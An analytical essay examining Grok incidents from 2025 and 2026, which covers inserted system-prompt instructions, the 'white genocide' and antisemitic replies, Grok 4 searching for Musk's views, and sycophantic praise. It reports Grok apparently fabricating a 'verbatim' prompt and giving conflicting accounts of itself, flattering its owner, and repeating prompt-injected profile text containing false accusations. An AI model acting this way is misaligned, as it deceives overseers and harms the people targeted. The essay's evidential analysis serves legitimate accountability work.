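404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quoted two researchers on the possible cause before xAI had explained anything. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta thought xAI was adding text in front of users' messages. He argued that a subtler change to the weights would have taken longer and affected only relevant questions. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the system prompt, but said xAI might instead have fine-tuned the model badly, or strengthened a concept inside it, as Anthropic did with Golden Gate Claude.

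Both of Riedl's alternatives can force a subject into unrelated answers, so Guzdial's argument does not rule them out. The form of the replies is slightly better evidence of an instruction. Golden Gate Claude worked the bridge into its answers, whereas Grok often answered the question and then changed the subject in a new paragraph, as a model might if instructed to raise a topic regardless of the question. But Grok did not always answer the question first. Czopek (2025), writing for PolitiFact, quotes a reply that did not mention baseball, although the question was about a baseball pitcher's pay.

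Grok's explanations conflicted. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that Grok answered no when CNBC asked whether someone had programmed it to promote the theory. But when the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci asked about its instructions, it produced what it called the verbatim text, an instruction to "accept the narrative of ‘white genocide’ in South Africa as real" and to reflect that view in its answers "even if the query is unrelated".

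The text fits the behaviour perfectly, but the behaviour was already public. Futurism's *Smoking Gun?* describes a different conversation in which Grok cited users' posts and news reports as evidence of tampering. If Grok could also draw on such reports when Tufekci asked, it had everything it needed to invent a suitable instruction. Suppose that Grok would print such a text 70% of the time if the instruction existed, and 35% of the time if it had only read about its own strange replies. The likelihood ratio for the content claim is then

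0.70 / 0.35 = 2

These percentages are guesses, but they show how little evidence a recovered text adds when the model could have worked out all of it from the news. A detail that was unreported at the time and later confirmed by xAI would have been much stronger evidence.

On the evening of 15 May, xAI announced that someone had made an unauthorised change to the X bot's prompt at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI says unauthorized modification made Grok spout white genocide* quotes xAI's statement that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The statement confirmed that text had been inserted into the prompt and had caused Grok's replies. It also confirmed the text's general subject, but xAI did not release the wording, so Tufekci's version is plausible but unconfirmed.

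xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after this incident. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* found mostly technical instructions in them and no sign of political influence. That is what one would expect if xAI had restored the earlier prompt before publishing it, so the files could neither confirm nor refute Tufekci's text.

It is also unclear how much of Grok's behaviour the inserted text affected. On 15 May, Grok expressed doubt that the Nazis had killed six million Jews and suggested that the figure might have been manipulated for political reasons. The Decoder reported on 19 May that xAI had not clarified whether this reply was connected to the unauthorised change, but *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* reports that the company blamed the change. A general instruction to distrust mainstream accounts could explain both kinds of reply, but outsiders would need the text to check.

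### July 2025: the antisemitic posts

Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added two instructions to Grok's published prompt: to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated. Users were already blaming these instructions for a shift to the right by the morning of 8 July, when *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported on them.

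That day Grok's account on X praised Adolf Hitler, made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". Outsiders pointed to the prompt's line about politically incorrect claims. *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”* reports that the line was removed from the published prompt that evening, which seemed to support them. They had a prompt that the company acknowledged, a change to it shortly before the behaviour began, and a reversal afterwards.

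xAI gave a different explanation three days later. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company blamed an update at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, which had mistakenly added a set of outdated instructions to the bot. Its engineers had experimented with removing parts of the text, and they named three harmful lines. These told Grok to be unafraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. xAI concluded that the lines made Grok echo extremist posts in the same thread. The copy of the statement in *Groks instructies* adds that the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

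Outsiders were therefore right to suspect the prompt and its wording about political correctness, but they blamed a different sentence. Later events suggest that their sentence alone was not enough to cause the posts. It was in Grok 4's prompt on 11 July, and xAI restored it to the bot on X on 15 July, with no known repeat of the praise for Hitler. It might still have contributed in combination with the other lines, especially since Grok 4 was a new model and may have responded to it differently.

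The public record supports part of xAI's timeline. An update that went live at 11 PM Pacific time and ran for 16 hours would have ended at 3 PM, or 6 PM Eastern. At around 6 PM Eastern, according to Czopek, Grok's account called its earlier posts an unacceptable error. The starting time matters more but is harder to check, because only xAI can show that the harmful text arrived on the night of 7 July. If it did, it fits the outbreak better than the instructions Grok had received over the weekend.

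If the instruction to match a post's tone was mainly responsible for Grok's hateful replies, those replies should have been much more common in threads that already contained hateful posts. Someone with a large archive of the replies could test this. Musk's comment that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" fits this explanation, but Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references appeared without any prompting from users.

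### Testing the published prompts through the API

The New York Times later tested how the prompts xAI had published at different dates affected Grok's political answers. Reporters supplied each prompt through the API and asked Grok 41 questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, citing a lack of neutral statistics. With the July instruction to be politically incorrect, it answered that more incidents were associated with the left.

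FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper as reporting that, by 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right and about a third to the left. The shifts to the right were mostly on government and the economy, and those to the left mostly on social issues such as abortion.

The count alone is weak evidence of an overall shift. Suppose 22 answers moved right and 14 moved left. If each answer were equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 24% of the time. The changes on particular questions are more convincing, as are the more neutral answers from a version of Grok without xAI's editorial instructions.

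This is the best outside evidence in any of the Grok cases that the prompt caused the behavior, because the reporters could change the prompt themselves. The method works only if the model behind the API stays the same between tests, and it can test only published prompt text. It could not have found the harmful lines that xAI identified after the antisemitic posts, because those lines were not in the published record.

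The evidence about who wrote these instructions is also better than it is for the February or May changes. Musk had publicly complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it, and xAI then published the new instructions as its own. Outsiders still don't know which person wrote them.

### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering a controversial question. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes how he paid for an account and reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and requested a one-word answer. The interface showed Grok searching the web for Musk's stance and searching X for Musk's posts on the subject. It then answered "Israel".

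The list of searches is better evidence than a model's description of its own reasoning, because it records the software's actions and their results. It shows what Grok did in that conversation, but not how often Grok behaved that way. Willison had seen two other examples of the same behavior, and one conversation in which Grok instead searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

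Willison doubted the obvious explanation, that a hidden instruction told Grok to follow Musk. Grok readily printed its system prompt, which included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question but none to consult Musk. He then asked for the full instructions for its search tool, and these didn't mention Musk either. The prompt also allowed Grok to discuss its guidelines if a user explicitly asked, so xAI did not appear to be hiding them.

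Willison guessed that Grok looked for Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it was combining two facts, that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. At another user's suggestion, he changed "who do you support" to "who should one support". This time Grok ran three web searches and two searches of X, ignored the one-word limit and produced a long comparison of both sides. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* adds that Grok did not search for Musk's views when asked a harmless question about the best type of mango.

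A rule to consult Musk on controversial subjects would explain the mango result, but it should have affected both versions of the question about Israel. The difference between their results therefore supports Willison's explanation, but only modestly, because he reports one run of each version and Grok's answers vary. Asking each version 20 times would have been a much stronger test.

On 15 July, xAI gave almost the same explanation as Willison. The company wrote that when a user asked for Grok's opinion, the model reasoned that it had none but that xAI had made it, and then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said. This supports Willison's guess, although xAI's engineers could have read his post, and an accident was less embarrassing for the company than a deliberate instruction.

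Even if the explanation is right, the system prompt may have been part of the cause. Its opening sentence identified the model as Grok 4, built by xAI. An investigator could have tested the effect of this sentence through the API by changing only the developer's name. If the searches for Musk had then stopped, the sentence would have been partly responsible for them, even though it doesn't mention him.

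xAI fixed the problem by changing the prompt. Willison identified the most relevant addition, which told Grok that its answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The fix does not show that the old prompt had caused the behaviour, any more than OpenAI's ban on goblins showed that a prompt had caused those.

According to the same statement, when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet because it had none, and found the "MechaHitler" meme. A newer model was now drawing on the antisemitic posts of an earlier one. xAI told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and later added that this applied "even when asked".

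### Later cases

404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website exposed the prompts for several characters that users could talk to. One character had instructions to convince users of conspiracy theories, such as the existence of a secret global cabal. Because the text came from xAI's own site, it was much stronger evidence of what the prompts contained than any output from Grok about itself. But these were prompts for special characters, so they would not explain a strange answer from ordinary Grok.

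In November 2025, Grok's account on X began praising Musk extravagantly, claiming for example that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* found that the private chatbot said James had the better physique, so the praise seemed to be confined to X. xAI had updated its published prompts three days earlier, but they contained no obvious cause and even included an instruction not to base answers on Musk's stated beliefs.

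Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to produce embarrassing answers, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. Some of the questions were provocative, but that does not explain why the private chatbot and the X bot answered the comparison with James differently. An unpublished instruction, a different model version or the posts that the X bot retrieved could each explain it. The evidence supports a difference between the two products, but not the claim that an instruction was inserted.

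In August 2026, users put false accusations against Musk and calls for his assassination in their X profiles, then got Grok to repeat the profiles in public replies. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* reports that the explanation in its headline came from Grok itself and that xAI made no formal statement. Anyone could easily establish the source of the words by comparing the replies with the profiles, but someone who saw only a screenshot of a reply might have blamed xAI's system prompt.

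### Where the signs agreed

The table compares the five main cases, using only what outsiders knew before xAI or Musk explained them.

| Case | Sudden onset | Confined to one product | Text available to outsiders | Claim with the best support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources on Musk and Trump, February 2025 | Yes | Unclear | The same specific sentence, from Grok's replies | Content |
| "White genocide", May 2025 | Yes | Apparently, the X account | A text from Grok that fitted the news reports | Difference |
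| Antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Yes | Apparently, the X account | Published prompt without the lines that xAI later blamed | Difference |
| Searches for Musk's views, July 2025 | From Grok 4's launch | Seen in Grok 4 | Recovered prompt with no instruction to consult Musk | Content, in that no such instruction appeared |
| Praise of Musk, November 2025 | Yes | Apparently, the X account | Published prompt with no obvious cause | Difference |

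In May, a sudden change, a single affected product and a recovered text all pointed to an inserted instruction, which xAI's statement confirmed. In July, the timing and the published text matched equally well, but people blamed the wrong sentence in the prompt because a second change, which outsiders could not see, had followed the visible one. The November praise also began suddenly and seemed confined to X, but no available text explained it, and xAI has not confirmed a prompt change.

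Outsiders could also establish what a hidden prompt said more easily than how it affected Grok's answers. The February instruction was real, but no one published a measurement of its effect. In July 2025, xAI tested the effects of individual lines, which outsiders could not do without the hidden text.

### What rested on the company's word

xAI's admissions that it had sent Grok a harmful instruction are fairly credible, because they embarrassed the company and agreed with what users had seen. Its statements about responsibility are harder to assess. Take Babuschkin's assurance that Musk had no part in the February change. Suppose that the company would say so 99% of the time if it were true, and 90% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is

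0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1

The assurance should therefore hardly change anyone's opinion, but that does not mean Musk was involved. The instruction's contents are poor evidence of who wrote it, because an employee hoping to please him might have written the same sentence.

xAI never named the person responsible for the May change. Gizmodo noted that the company's statement strongly suggested an insider without plainly calling that person an employee. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* and The Decoder's report on the New York Times test nevertheless attribute the change to an employee. Chauvin and colleagues list three Grok incidents in 2025 as the work of rogue employees or bad updates, citing only Babuschkin and xAI. These later accounts add no evidence, because they all depend on xAI.

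xAI's disclosures may also be incomplete. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its prompts, but less than two months later Grok was running on instructions that were not in the public record. The omission may be innocent. xAI described the instructions as outdated, and if it had retired them before it began publishing in May, they would never have entered the public history. But anyone who checked that history on 8 July would have seen a different prompt from the one Grok was receiving.
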